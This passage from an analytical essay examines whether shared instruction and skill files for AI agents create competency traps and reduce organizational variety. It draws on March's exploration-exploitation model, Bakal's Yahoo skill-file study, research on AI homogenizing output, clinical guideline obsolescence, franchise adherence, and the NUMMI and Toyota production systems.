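Corrections also reduce the pressure to look for a better method. Levinthal and March observe that when people lower down adapt to a policy's faults, their managers have less reason to change the policy. Corrections to a context file can have the same effect. A team that has had to work around a clumsy deployment method nine times might start asking whether to replace it. But if the file has nine lines telling agents how to work around the method's problems, they can complete deployments without anyone complaining about it.

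Some corrections, such as a note that the test database takes a minute to start, would be useful under any method, while others only make sense as part of the old one. Levitt and March noted that routines keep the lessons of history without the history itself, which makes it hard to tell the two kinds of correction apart afterwards. Separating them would be worth the trouble. If carrying over the general lessons let the new method start at 60% instead of 50%, it would beat the original 70% on the seventh use, and its record would catch up on the thirteenth.

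All this assumes that the files make agents better, and the evidence is mixed. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) cites Liu and colleagues, who found that context files cut agents' running time by 28% and token use by 16%, but also Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that simple context files lowered task success rates and raised costs by over 20%. A file that doesn't help can't create a competency trap in the strict sense, though a team that believes it helps may be just as reluctant to start again.

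### A reply from Yahoo

Bakal's paper defends skill files. Bakal led the introduction of 87 of them at Yahoo, mostly for infrastructure work such as setting up cloud services and deploying software. The paper nevertheless accepts that skill files are a form of exploitation, since they record known best practices, and that an organization with skill files for most of its work may therefore end up in the competency trap. Bakal names three mechanisms that should keep exploration going.

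When no skill file covers a task, an agent falls back on its own general reasoning. This preserves some exploration, but not where the competency trap arises. The trap concerns tasks for which the organization already has a method and is good at it, and those tasks are the most likely to have a skill file. The room for exploration also shrinks with each new file.

Bakal also proposes giving agents more autonomy where the risk is low. Autonomy in Bakal's framework mainly means acting without human approval, and how much an agent gets depends on how many of the organization's standards an automatic check can verify. This freedom would help the organization find better methods if agents used it to try different ones, but an agent could have complete autonomy in this sense and still follow the same procedure every time. A check based on the current standards might even reject a better procedure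 that departs from them.

The most promising mechanism is a shared library that the engineers who use the skill files also maintain. An engineer who finds a better method could write it up, and others could adopt it without repeating the early failures. This had hardly begun at Yahoo, where most contributions during the survey period came from the team that ran the library because engineers elsewhere had trouble getting permissions. Yahoo was working on the permissions problem, and the initial period lasted only 57 days, so it would be unfair to call the idea a failure. Yahoo also had no automatic check for outdated copies, and some engineers were using versions a month old.

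Bakal surveyed 67 engineers, 40 of whom were active users. The active users estimated that the skill files saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week, and 75% agreed that the files reduced mental effort. This is decent evidence that people like the current methods, though half of the active users had also recently received a more capable model. The survey can't show whether Yahoo is overlooking better methods. If anything, immediate savings like this make a competency trap attractive.

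Engineers who kept using their own workflows were perhaps the best source of exploration at Yahoo, although Bakal lists this habit among the barriers to adoption. Only 238 of roughly 2,000 engineers had installed the skill files, and one who had wrote, "I have my own workflow that I keep using despite installing it". Such engineers may be in small competency traps of their own, but they are also practicing alternatives. If one of those alternatives is better, somebody at Yahoo already knows how to use it. Whether an organization should want its people to work differently from one another is a separate question from how it treats a single new method.

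### Do cheap trials shorten the losing stretch?

Agents could make this problem much smaller. A human team might need months to use a new method 25 times, and its members would have to put up with the early failures while customers waited. Agents can often work through 25 old tasks in an afternoon, without harming anyone when they fail. In the example, the new method led to only 1.2 extra failures during the period when it did worse than the old one. Testing it away from live work would remove nearly all the harm from those failures.

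But speed can also make the trap worse. Levitt and March distinguished learning quickly *within* a new method, which lowers the risk of getting stuck with an inferior one, from learning quickly *among* methods, which raises it. Quick trials make both easier. A team that has its agents practice one new method and update its file after every failure will get past the thirteenth use sooner, but if it spends the same budget briefly trying fifty methods, it will reject many that would have proved better with practice.

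Karpathy's training experiment is closer to the quick tries. Some changes to a training recipe slow a model down at first and help only in a longer run, and the experiment would reject these because it judges each change after five minutes. That rule is still reasonable if five-minute results usually predict longer ones, but a team would have to run some of the rejected changes for longer to find out.

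An organization can also change methods too often. Levinthal and March describe a failure trap, in which an organization drops each new idea before it has had time to work, then does the same with the next. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones tend to do poorly until people have experience with them. When switching methods was hard, people had to stick with one for a while. A team that can change its agents' working method by editing a file has lost that protection, and could spend a year trying one method after another, dropping each after ten uses.

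Trials that are easy to run help most when the team can quickly tell whether a task succeeded, as with a program that either passes its tests or doesn't. They help much less when results arrive slowly. A company that tries new hiring criteria, for instance, will still need a year or two to find out whether it hired better people.

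## Does one shared set of instructions use up the variety an organization learns from?

An organization can only try methods that somebody has thought of, however easy trials become. Many come from people who already do the work a little differently, such as the Yahoo engineers who kept their own workflows after installing the company's skill files. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, modeled what happens to such differences when everyone also learns from a common source. In his model, the organization runs out of people who disagree with it, which is a different problem from a competency trap, where an organization gives up on a new method too soon.

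### March's model

The model treats reality as 30 independent yes-or-no facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Fifty people start with random beliefs about these facts. Each belief can be 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). The organization has a *code*, which is its official set of beliefs about the same facts. The code starts at 0 on all of them. March meant it to represent the language, beliefs and practices that organizations teach their recruits.

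Each period, people learn from the code. If the code contains a belief on a question and a person's belief differs, the person adopts the code's belief with probability p₁, the rate of socialization.

The code also learns from people, but only from a "superior group" whose beliefs match reality on more points than the code does. If most of this group disagrees with the code on some point, the code switches to the majority's view with probability

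1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ

Here p₂ is the code's learning rate, and k is the number of people in the superior group who differ from the code on that point minus the number who agree with it. Nobody in the model observes reality directly, so the code picks up the superior group's mistakes along with its knowledge.

Suppose one of the 30 facts is whether a one-point gain on the invented research team's test is usually real. Such gains are usually real, but the code still records them as noise. Seven people are right about more of the 30 facts than the code is. Five of them think such gains are real and two agree with the code, so k is 3. If p₂ is 0.5, the probability that this entry in the code is corrected this period is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If p₂ is 0.1, the probability is only about 27%.

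Meanwhile, the five dissenters are learning from the code. If p₁ is 0.1, most of them will probably still disagree next period. If p₁ is 0.9, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five will have switched to the wrong view by then. If they all switch before the code changes, none of them can correct it.

### Slow learners and newcomers

In March's model, everyone eventually agrees with the code, and beliefs then stop changing, whether or not they are true. March ran the model 80 times at each setting and measured how much the organization knew by then. It knew more when people adopted the code slowly, because the code can learn only from people who differ from it. It knew the most, by far, when the code learned quickly and people adopted it slowly. When people adopted the code quickly, a slower-learning code did better, presumably because a fast one settled on poor early information that everyone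 then copied.

March also mixed fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) with slow ones (p₁ = 0.1), and the mixed population ended up knowing more than a uniform one with the same average learning rate. Slow learners contributed most of the improvement in the code, but fast learners benefited most because they adopted each improvement as it arrived. Individuals therefore have no personal reason to learn slowly, even though the organization needs some slow learners.

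Turnover can have a similar effect. March replaced some people each period with recruits whose beliefs were random. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, and turnover lowered the average person's knowledge. But where socialization was fast, moderate turnover improved the code. The code already contained most of what the veterans knew, while a recruit occasionally had a correct belief that it lacked.

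This matters most when the world changes. March let each fact flip with a probability of 2% per period. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then deteriorated until it was no better than chance. Once everyone agrees, nobody knows more than the code, so nobody's beliefs can improve it, and it stays the same while the facts change. A code that is 90% correct when it stops changing would be about 70% correct after 17 periods and 60% after 34. When March replaced 10% of the people each period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

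### When the individuals are AI agents

A context file closely resembles March's code. Since agents mostly act on the file from the start, their p₁ is close to 1, higher than any rate in March's charts. Agents don't carry rival beliefs from one session to the next, so new beliefs in the file have to come from someone or something else.

Turnover among agents doesn't add much variety, even though each session starts with a fresh agent. March's recruits arrived with different beliefs and kept them for a while, whereas agents running on the same model start with much the same beliefs and read the file before doing any work. March warned that turnover is a much weaker source of exploration when recruits' beliefs are already close to the organization's. A new model might bring better beliefs, but every agent would get the same ones at once, and agents would still follow the file wherever the two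 conflict.

People can still hold rival beliefs. The best setting in March's model would mean changing the file quickly, using changes from people who don't follow it closely themselves. An organization that requires all its staff to use the same skill files may be able to change the files quickly but lose the people who could suggest changes. Yahoo's holdouts resemble March's slow learners quite closely, and they too went unrewarded.

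Unlike March's fifty people, agents run tests and see the results, so a team can correct its file even if nobody disagreed with it beforehand. A team can also create disagreement. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends March's model, found that unconstrained experimentation greatly helps an organization learn, provided it doesn't go too far. If the invented team gave some of its agents a lower bar, those agents would never drift back to the majority view, and unlike human slow learners, they wouldn't be worse off for disagreeing with it.

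In other ways the model makes organizations look better at learning than they are. March's code always learns from the people who know more, but a real team often can't tell whose judgment is better until long afterwards. The code also updates itself every period, whereas a real file changes only when somebody edits it, so its p₂ might be zero for months and then close to 1 on the day someone reopens it.

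In March's model, the code also doesn't change people's beliefs on questions it doesn't cover. By analogy, a short instruction file would preserve more variety than a long one. That works for people because they fill the gaps in their own ways, but agents running on the same AI model may all fill them in much the same way.

### Adding repositories and learning machines

The simulated people in March's model couldn't learn directly from one another. Kane and Alavi (2005), in *Information Technology and Organizational Learning*, rebuilt the model with 100 people in ten groups and added three ways to do so. People could learn face to face within their own group. They could also use e-mail, which reached across groups but carried only a third of a person's knowledge at a time. Finally, each group had a repository of best practices, which stored the majority view and was open to everyone.

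Repositories produced the fastest early gains, but learning stopped within the first few rounds, and by about round 8 people's knowledge hardly differed. E-mail produced slower gains but overtook the other methods by about round 15, because people who pass on only part of what they know differ in their knowledge for longer. Using ten repositories instead of one didn't preserve variety, because everyone could consult all of them and learned from whichever ones contained more knowledge.

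A context file is more like a repository than an e-mail, so this fairly directly supports the worry about variety. But in the simulations, organizations that combined all three methods ended up knowing at least as much as those that relied on one, even though the repositories still removed differences quickly. Kane and Alavi concluded that even a little use of repositories has a large effect. In the later journal version, Kane and Alavi (2007) added that the effects depend on the organization, its environment, and how it combines the tools.

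Unlike a repository, which only stores what people put into it, a machine-learning system can learn on its own. *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (Sturm, 2023) summarizes 2021 simulations by Sturm and seven colleagues in which people and machine-learning systems both contribute to an organization's knowledge. Systems that learned well from the start reduced the need for people to explore. People's adjustments to the systems mostly helped, but the benefit could shrink or turn into harm. For instance, when the system was capable and people explored, a moderate amount of adjustment worked best.

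They also found that relying on machine knowledge can help an organization in a turbulent environment, which seems to contradict March's picture of a frozen code. For this to work, people have to keep exploring, and the organization has to turn the beliefs of its most knowledgeable people into machine knowledge quickly, invest heavily in setting up the systems, and coordinate them well with its staff. This is close to March's best setting, in which the code learns fast and people remain varied. The more turbulent the environment, the more the organization gained from fast codification.

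This supports the argument that keeping standing instructions in a file makes corrections fast, which is most valuable when conditions change often. But the systems in these simulations also learned on their own, which written instructions can't do, so the organization would depend even more on people who are still exploring.

Sturm's dissertation also includes a real case from the trading desk of a company called AllGI. A machine-learning system there learned, partly from the human traders' trades, which of 22 trading algorithms to use in different market conditions. Before AllGI began showing the traders the system's advice, their choices matched what it would have advised in 5.3% of trades. Afterwards, they matched in 34.0%.

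The traders became more like the system, and the desk's overall performance improved. But they still didn't follow its advice in about two-thirds of trades, and they departed from it more often when the market was difficult. They also used a wider range of algorithms than the system did, and when AllGI retrained the system on their trades, its advice changed too. In one set of simple cases, the algorithm it recommended most often was replaced by another. This is only a before-and-after comparison covering 96 trading days at one desk, and other things may have changed in that time. Still, it shows that variety survived alongside a shared source of advice that the traders were free to ignore. Agents under standing instructions have much less freedom to ignore them.

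### Choosing from a shared catalogue

March's 30 facts are independent, so a belief that is right for one person is right for everyone. Working methods often depend on one another, so a testing routine that suits one team may be a nuisance for another that releases software differently. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, by Almirall and Tucci, models this with 100 firms that each make 48 yes-or-no decisions over 400 rounds, where how well one choice works depends on some of the others.

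Each firm improves by changing one decision at a time. When no single change helps, it can learn from other firms. In one version of the model, it copies part of what the best firm among ten neighbors does. In another, it consults a public catalogue of partial practices shared by several leading firms. It works out how up to ten of these practices would perform in its own case and adopts the best.

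Almirall and Tucci measured diversity as the share of distinct set-ups among the firms. Over the last 200 rounds, copying the best neighbor cut this share by 0.140, to 0.839, while choosing from the catalogue cut it by 0.060, to 0.915. The two versions had about equally good solutions at round 200, but by round 400 the catalogue had also led to better ones. The versions differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether the catalogue or the local choosing caused the difference.

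Letting each firm choose among practices helped little when the firms were nearly identical. Comparing ten practices instead of taking the only one on offer improved the best solution by 0.0091 in the most diverse industries and 0.0004 in the least diverse. Firms that have had the same experience offer much the same advice, so there is little to choose between. An organization with hundreds of skill files could have the same problem if they all come from one central team.

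When Almirall and Tucci also forced firms to adopt whichever practice had the most support, the best solution got worse by 0.0099, about a third of the gap between the most and least diverse industries. Surprisingly, the firms became less alike. Pairs of firms differed on an average of 22.6 decisions, up from 18.1, because the required practice suited each firm badly in a different way, and each made different changes to fix the problems.

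Something similar could happen with a required skill file if teams are free to make their own adjustments. Their practices would vary a lot, but many of the differences would be workarounds. If the file also dictates the surrounding steps, teams can't make those adjustments and would have to work with instructions that fit badly.

The paper's warning that popular practices can outlive their usefulness comes from runs in which Almirall and Tucci redrew the whole landscape at round 200, making everything the firms had learned about what works irrelevant. Fewer than one in twelve practices in the catalogue lost its support among the leading firms, but only because those firms hadn't yet had time to change. The catalogue's option diversity, meaning how much its practices differed in value to a given firm, fell by more than 40%. For the moment, a firm did no better by comparing ten practices than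 by taking one at random.

An administrator who judges skill files by how often people use them could make the same mistake. In the model, the problem soon passes because firms try new things and the catalogue updates itself from what the leaders now do. Within about twenty rounds, the catalogue is almost as useful as before. When Almirall and Tucci kept old practices in the catalogue on purpose, the average firm did slightly better if nothing had changed and worse after a complete disruption. The best solution wasn't affected in the same way, so most of the harm fell on ordinary firms. A company's skill files are more like the catalogue that keeps old practices, because they stay until somebody removes them.

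### What simulations can and cannot show

A simulation can show that a few assumptions are enough to produce a result and identify which one is responsible. March's slow learners help because the code has nobody else to learn from. If the code could also learn from test results, the slow learners would matter less. You can check such reasoning without collecting data, and use it to decide what to look for in a real organization.

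March's model can't show how large the effect is in a real company or how soon it arrives. Its periods have no set length, so 17 of them could be 17 weeks or 17 years. The results also depend on when the modeler ends the simulation. Slow learning does better if the simulation runs until everyone agrees, but repositories are ahead in the early rounds, and a company that has to survive the year may reasonably prefer the early gains. People in March's model can also disagree with the organizational code without causing harm, whereas in a real software team, six ways of deploying the same program can cause outages.

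A common rule makes everyone alike in March's model, where the facts are independent, but not in Almirall and Tucci's, where firms have to repair a bad fit. Real instructions involve both situations, so finding out whether they make everyone alike requires measurements.

### How much shared AI narrows what people produce

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea or for up to five. A separate group of 600 people rated the stories. Those by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher on novelty and 9.0% higher on usefulness, and the least creative writers gained most.

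The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how close each story's content was to the average of the others. Among people writing alone, these similarity scores covered a range of 8.1 points. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 10.7% of that range, and access to five raised it by 8.9%. The effect is modest, but each idea was just three sentences long and writers could ignore it.

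*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds that using the same AI agent improves individual work and reduces the effort it takes, but collective diversity falls as more of a population adopts the agent. Giving people more detailed control over the collaboration and using agents that behave more differently from one another help preserve diversity. These results fit the models reasonably well, since narrowing depends on how many people share a source and how much of their work they take from it.

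People in these studies wrote with AI help, whereas agents under standing instructions do most of the work themselves. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most research on diversity in human-AI collaboration has treated the AI as an assistant, although AI now sometimes runs most of the process.

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much to collective diversity as essays GPT-4 wrote alone. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) objects that such comparisons reveal little about people who write with AI. That objection is fair for students, but the comparison is more relevant to agents when they work alone. GPT-4 is an old model, though, and newer ones may vary more or less.

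The best evidence against a general narrowing comes from programming. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, between 2019 and mid-2026. Many programs set a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. Programmers have long liked to use 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% by May 2026.

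Burtch then compared whole programs within each contest, measuring their wording separately from their approach to the problem. After ChatGPT's release, the wording became more alike, especially in routine parts such as variable names and data loading, but the approaches did not. Burtch found the same pattern among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so newcomers don't explain it. The programs with the most unusual wording also stayed as unusual as before, which matters if March is right that a few dissenters can give an organization enough variety to learn from.

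In contests with more signs of AI-written code, approaches were slightly more alike too, though the association was about half as strong as for wording. Kaggle rewards people for beating everyone else, which gives them more reason than most employees have to try something different.

Burtch's explanation is that people converge only on the choices they leave to AI. A contestant might specify the algorithm but leave the random seed to the model, which usually uses 42. Burtch expects approaches to converge too if people start leaving those to AI.

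If that is right, standing instructions make work within an organization less varied. Every agent follows the same file, and they all tend to fall back on the same model's defaults for anything it doesn't cover. The remaining variety comes mainly from the choices people still make task by task. But the files could increase variety between organizations. If a company writes down its own way of testing software, its agents move away from the default they would otherwise share with other companies' agents. An industry of companies with distinctive files might have plenty of variety to learn from, even if each company has little internally. That benefit shrinks if companies copy their files from one another.

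These studies measured the effect of sharing a model. None compared teams that shared an instruction file with teams that didn't, so they don't show how much further, if at all, a shared file reduces variety.

### Reliability and the chance of being best

Losing variety isn't always bad. In a second model in March's 1991 paper, organizations compete, and each one's result varies randomly around its average. Raising an organization's average always improves its chance of beating a single rival, but variability matters more against many rivals because the winner is usually an organization with an exceptional result.

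Suppose a company that starts out level with its rivals adopts standing instructions that raise its average performance by half a standard deviation and halve its own standard deviation. Against one rival, its chance of coming first rises from 50% to about 67%. Against 100 rivals, that chance falls from 1 in 101 to about 1 in 1,800, even though its results are better on average and more reliable. March already suspected that information technology often makes results more reliable faster than it raises their average.

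This is an excellent trade for the Finnish accounting firm's invoices, because a bad tax code costs money and there is little to gain from a brilliant one. The invented research team has more to lose, because one exceptional change to the training recipe can be worth more than a year of dependable small ones.

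## What did written procedures do to organizations before AI?

Companies were trading variety for reliability long before they had AI agents. They wrote quality manuals, franchise handbooks and assembly instructions, and medical bodies wrote guidelines for doctors. Researchers have followed some of these documents for a decade or more. AI instruction files are only a few years old, so the older record is the closest thing to long-run evidence about standing instructions. The comparison has one large weakness, which is that people read the older documents and can ignore them.

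### Quality certificates and patents

ISO 9000 is a set of quality-management standards that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1987. To be certified, a company documents its processes, and an outside body checks that it follows them. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, gives the principle as "Document what you do and do what you document."

Benner and Tushman (2002), in *Process management and technological innovation*, studied how written procedures affected invention at paint and photography companies from 1980 to 1999. They counted each company's ISO 9000 certificates and estimated how much of the knowledge behind each of its patents the company had already used in earlier ones. They classified a patent built entirely on unfamiliar knowledge as exploration and one built mostly on familiar knowledge as exploitation.

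As photography companies collected more certificates, they produced significantly fewer patents based entirely on knowledge that was new to them. The same pattern was weaker among paint companies. Photography patents based on up to about 40% familiar knowledge also became less common relative to those based on 80% or more.

Benner and Tushman suggest that process management, which includes documenting how work is done, reduces variation in a company's routines and also influences which innovations it selects. Benner described a version of the second effect to Knowledge at Wharton. A company that tries to improve its patenting process will probably count patents, because novelty is hard to measure. It may well end up with more patents that are each less inventive than before.

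The study covers a long period, but the companies chose when to seek certificates. A photography company that had decided to cut the cost of film might have sought certificates and reduced its exploratory research for that same reason, without the certificates causing the reduction. A drop in exploratory patents isn't always a loss, either. Benner says that paint companies were mainly trying to cut costs and reduce solvents, and refining what they already knew may have been the right way to do that. Photography, however, was about to go digital, and Benner and Tushman speculate that process management may have contributed to the slow responses of Polaroid and Kodak.

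Benner and Tushman (2003) generalize this contrast in *Exploitation, exploration, and process management*. They argue that process management helps organizations in stable settings but conflicts with all but incremental change. They want companies to keep it, but with separate units for refining and for exploring. Benner warns that the refining unit's habits tend to spread to the exploring unit. An instruction file that the IT department places on every machine makes that very easy.

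### How fast expert advice goes out of date

Patents can show that a company's inventions narrowed, but not that any particular written rule became wrong. Researchers can measure this more directly in medicine, where experts review studies and write recommendations for doctors, called clinical guidelines, that later studies can contradict.

*Validity of the agency for healthcare research and quality clinical practice guidelines* (Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues, 2001) checked whether 17 guidelines that a US government agency still had in circulation were valid. Shekelle and colleagues surveyed 170 members of the panels that wrote the guidelines, 71% of whom replied, and searched nearly 7,000 titles for new evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, and three were still valid. The evidence on the last was inconclusive. From the ages at which the guidelines became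 outdated, Shekelle and colleagues estimated that a tenth were out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8. They recommended checking guidelines every three years.

Those two estimates imply that most of the guidelines held up for several years and then many failed close together. If they had expired at a steady rate, losing a tenth in 3.6 years would have meant losing half in about 24 years. With only 17 guidelines, the exact pattern is uncertain, but an organization that checked its rules after two years, found them sound and stopped checking could be badly wrong by the sixth year.

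The agency's own summary, *Current Validity of AHRQ Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2002), lists the seven guidelines that would be better withdrawn, including those on heart failure, unstable angina and depression. A guideline could be listed because new evidence cast doubt on one of its key recommendations or called for one it lacked. In the second case, a doctor who followed the text would do nothing wrong but would still miss a better treatment. Like a competency trap, this problem is hard to notice, largely because following the procedure produces no obvious error.

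Individual recommendations also go out of date. Of 113 recommendations sampled from four guidelines in Spain's national health system, an estimated 92% were still valid after one year, 81% after three and 78% after four. If a document contained 20 recommendations that aged independently at this rate, the chance that all of them would still be valid after a year would be 0.92²⁰, or about 19%. A long document will therefore usually contain something out of date, even when nearly all of it is still valid.

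Checking the Spanish guidelines for outdated recommendations took 43 people 1,171 hours, and the reviewers agreed poorly on which new studies were important enough to reopen a recommendation. Someone could check Supabase's React version by opening a file, but nobody can settle a judgment about treating depression that way.

2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site, summarizes research on the strongest class of recommendation in American cardiology guidelines. About 80% of these recommendations survived unchanged into the next edition. Those based on several randomized trials survived best, while those based on one trial, non-randomized studies or expert opinion were the most likely to be reversed or dropped. The researchers, quoted in Medical Xpress (2014), want weakly supported recommendations re-evaluated more often, and want guideline bodies to explain why they drop a recommendation. By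 this standard, the invented team's two-point line is fragile because it rests on one team's measurements of one test.

Organizations usually set a review date to keep written procedures from going out of date. Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001) point out in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* that a fixed date wastes effort when a field changes slowly and comes too late when it changes quickly.

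This evidence measures how long written advice stays right. It doesn't measure how long doctors keep following the advice after that, or compare them with doctors who have no guideline. A doctor working from memory may be applying what a professor taught twenty years ago, with no publication date to show how old the advice is.

### Franchise outlets that departed from the plan

The best evidence for following written procedures exactly comes from franchising, where a company sells people the right to run copies of a business that already works. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, 2012) examined whether outlets of one large franchise survived better when they copied its template accurately or adapted it.

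MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success* gives the figures from an earlier version of the study, which the team presented in 2007. It covered nearly 2,500 outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001 and sold photocopying, office supplies and business services. During that time, 111 closed. Headquarters recommended 12 products and the share of sales each should bring in, from 36% for the first to 2% for the twelfth.

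An outlet whose sales differed from this mix by one standard deviation was about twice as likely to fail. The same was true of an outlet whose share of revenue from products not on the list was one standard deviation above average. Both estimates account for an outlet's size, past growth, changes of owner and nearby competitors.

Their explanation is that nobody fully knows why a complicated business works. An owner who adds a product may also have to hire and train people differently, and may unknowingly damage something that mattered. *Scaling Rapidly While Maintaining Adherence to Operational Routines*, a later study of a large franchise chain, adds that inexperienced outlets tend to underrate the routines they are given and to be overconfident about finding better ones. This is a good argument for leaving some standing instructions alone, because an instruction given without a reason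 may be obsolete but may also be the only remaining record of a lesson that was hard to learn.

About 4 in 100 outlets closed, so more than nine in ten would stay open even at the doubled risk. The researchers had no data on costs and couldn't say which outlets were most profitable. Some outlets might also have tried odd products because they were already in trouble, though allowing for past growth partly addresses this.

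The study's larger limitation is that it measured only how deviation affected the outlet that deviated. In March's model, the organization gains from people who differ from its code, though those people often do worse themselves. The other 2,400 copy shops may still have learned something from one that tried a new service and closed. The study doesn't show whether headquarters ever learned from deviating outlets, or whether any that survived had a better mix than the official one.

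The timing of changes seems to matter. Jensen, who worked on the franchise study, also studied how people who had bought the rights to the Mail Boxes Etc. brand built networks of outlets in 23 countries. Each buyer received a 52-week plan. According to BYU News, Jensen concluded that buyers couldn't innovate successfully if they changed things before they understood the business, though later innovation could work.

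Franchise chains also have to spend a lot to keep people following the plan. *Scaling Rapidly While Maintaining Adherence to Operational Routines* (2022) used records of every US outlet that a Fortune 100 non-food chain opened over eleven years. The chain's area managers open new outlets and also police existing ones through inspections and mystery shoppers. The faster an area expanded, the less closely its existing outlets followed the routines. The effect was weaker for outlets with more experience and in areas where managers had already seen outlets fail after lapses.

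### Car workers who wrote their own standards

In the early 1880s the engineer Frederick Taylor began timing workers' movements so that specialists could choose one best way to do each job. Adler (1992), in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, found a surprising amount of learning at a factory run on these lines, New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota in Fremont, California.

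NUMMI opened in 1984 in a plant that GM had closed two years earlier. The old plant had been among GM's worst for productivity and quality, and 85% of the workers NUMMI hired had worked there. Within two years, NUMMI was the most productive car assembly plant in the country. Absenteeism averaged 2.5%, down from about 25%.

Work at NUMMI was more tightly scripted than at the old GM plant. Everyone who did a task had to follow the same sequence, timed to the second. Jobs at the old plant kept an experienced worker busy for about 45 seconds of every minute, while the norm at NUMMI was closer to 57. But GM had employed 82 industrial engineers to design the jobs, whereas NUMMI had teams of workers time the tasks and write the standards themselves, in agreement with the other shift and neighboring teams. It employed no industrial engineers. Workers could propose a change at any time, but they followed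 the existing standard until the plant adopted the change. More than 70% of workers made suggestions each year.

Joel Smith, a union representative, told Adler how job design had usually worked in the industry. An engineer would design a job in an office. The foreman would agree to the design and then change it, and the worker would agree with the foreman and then do something else. The plant's written procedure didn't describe how anyone worked, so changing it didn't improve the work. Rick Madrid, a team leader, pointed out that if everyone does a job the same way, the team can find where a defect came from.

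Very detailed rules evidently didn't make NUMMI slow to change. Bill Borton, who managed the plant's stamping department, said that the department's best line went from 240 pieces an hour to nearly 400 in two years. He credited over 90% of the gain to training and workers' suggestions. He also said that NUMMI could switch to a new line speed in four to six weeks, while a traditional plant might need six months to a year.

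Some workers were less impressed. Carlos Romero, who worked on the assembly line, saw no reason to report spare seconds when management would only fill them with more work. Bob Silva said that young workers on the night shift set a pace that older ones couldn't match, and that management then held everyone to it. Lamar Huntzinger liked the idea of analyzing a job but complained that the standards often left out real tasks, such as fetching parts or replacing a broken tool. Standards can still be wrong when the workers who use them write them, and some workers may have reasons to withhold what they know.

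Adler interviewed 16 people, most of them managers, team leaders or union officials, and accepts that one case can't prove a theory. Besides its different rules, NUMMI had new management, a different relationship with the union and greater trust than the old plant. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* disputes the claim, which it attributes to Adler and a colleague, that intensified Taylorism is the only way to organize learning in this kind of production. It contrasts NUMMI with Uddevalla, a Volvo plant in Sweden where small teams built whole cars. The objection is fair, but NUMMI is needed here only as evidence that strict standards *can* go with rapid learning.

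### A standard that contains a prediction

In *Decoding the DNA of the Toyota Production System*, Spear and Bowen (1999) explain how strictness might help. They spent four years studying more than 40 plants in the United States, Europe and Japan, only some of which used Toyota's system.

At Toyota's plant in Kentucky, installing the right front seat of a Camry consists of seven tasks that should take 55 seconds in total. The worker should finish the fourth task after 31 seconds, and marks on the floor divide the work area into tenths. If the worker passes the sixth mark and is still on task 4, both the worker and the team leader can see at once that the job is behind schedule. Spear and Bowen describe each such standard as a pair of hypotheses, that the person can do the work as specified and that doing it this way produces a seat without defects. Each installation tests both hypotheses,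 and when one fails, the team retrains the worker or changes the standard.

At a typical American plant, by contrast, some operators put in the front bolts first and others the rear bolts, without anyone realizing it. Suppose half the operators use each order, and one order leads to defects in 1% of cars and the other in 2%. The plant would record a defect rate of 1.5%, and managers couldn't tell from that figure that the order of the bolts mattered.

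This can be reconciled with March's model, in which an organization learns from differences between people, because the model assumes the organization knows what each person believes. A factory can't learn from differences nobody has noticed. Toyota removes the variation that nobody recorded and then introduces new variation on purpose, one change at a time, stating the expected result of each. At a mattress factory belonging to the Toyota group, workers who had learned to do this redesigned how they attached edging tape and cut defects by 90%. Over eleven years, the factory went from 200 types of mattress to 850 and doubled its productivity.

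The expectation has to be an actual prediction. In another factory, a group had cut the time to switch a machine between parts from 15 minutes to seven and a half, but they had aimed for five. Hajime Ohba, a Toyota manager, asked why they had missed the target. They had only hoped for five minutes and had never worked out what their changes should achieve, so they couldn't learn from missing it which of their assumptions was wrong.

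Toyota codified its work in extreme detail but never wrote down the principles behind it or how to question it. Supervisors teach the principles by asking workers how they know they are doing the job correctly.

### How an organization's rules accumulate

Factories like these revise a rule soon after it fails. Offices and universities are slower, and two studies looked at when they write and change rules. In 1998 the sociologist Martin Schulz examined the rule books of a large American university and found that the more rules it already had, the more slowly it added new ones. This contradicted the idea that each rule creates a need for more. Schulz's explanation was that once a rule covers a recurring problem, that problem no longer prompts anyone to write another.

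In *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), March, Schulz and Zhou tracked when Stanford University's written rules were created, changed or lapsed over roughly a century. They treated the rule book as a record of past problems and the solutions people had found. On this view, rules change when particular problems draw bursts of attention, and little prompts people to reconsider a rule that causes no visible problems.

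This is good news for anyone who fears endless paperwork, but less so for a rule like the two-point line, which turns the question of what to do about small gains into a routine and then produces no complaints. People want rules to absorb problems, but this also removes occasions to reconsider the rules.

### Why the results differ

The effect of written procedures depends heavily on how fast conditions change. The link between certificates and narrower patents was stronger in photography, which was in upheaval, than in paint. The franchise study covers one decade of one kind of business, and its template had already worked at other sites, so it can't show how accurate copying would affect a chain whose customers were about to want something else.

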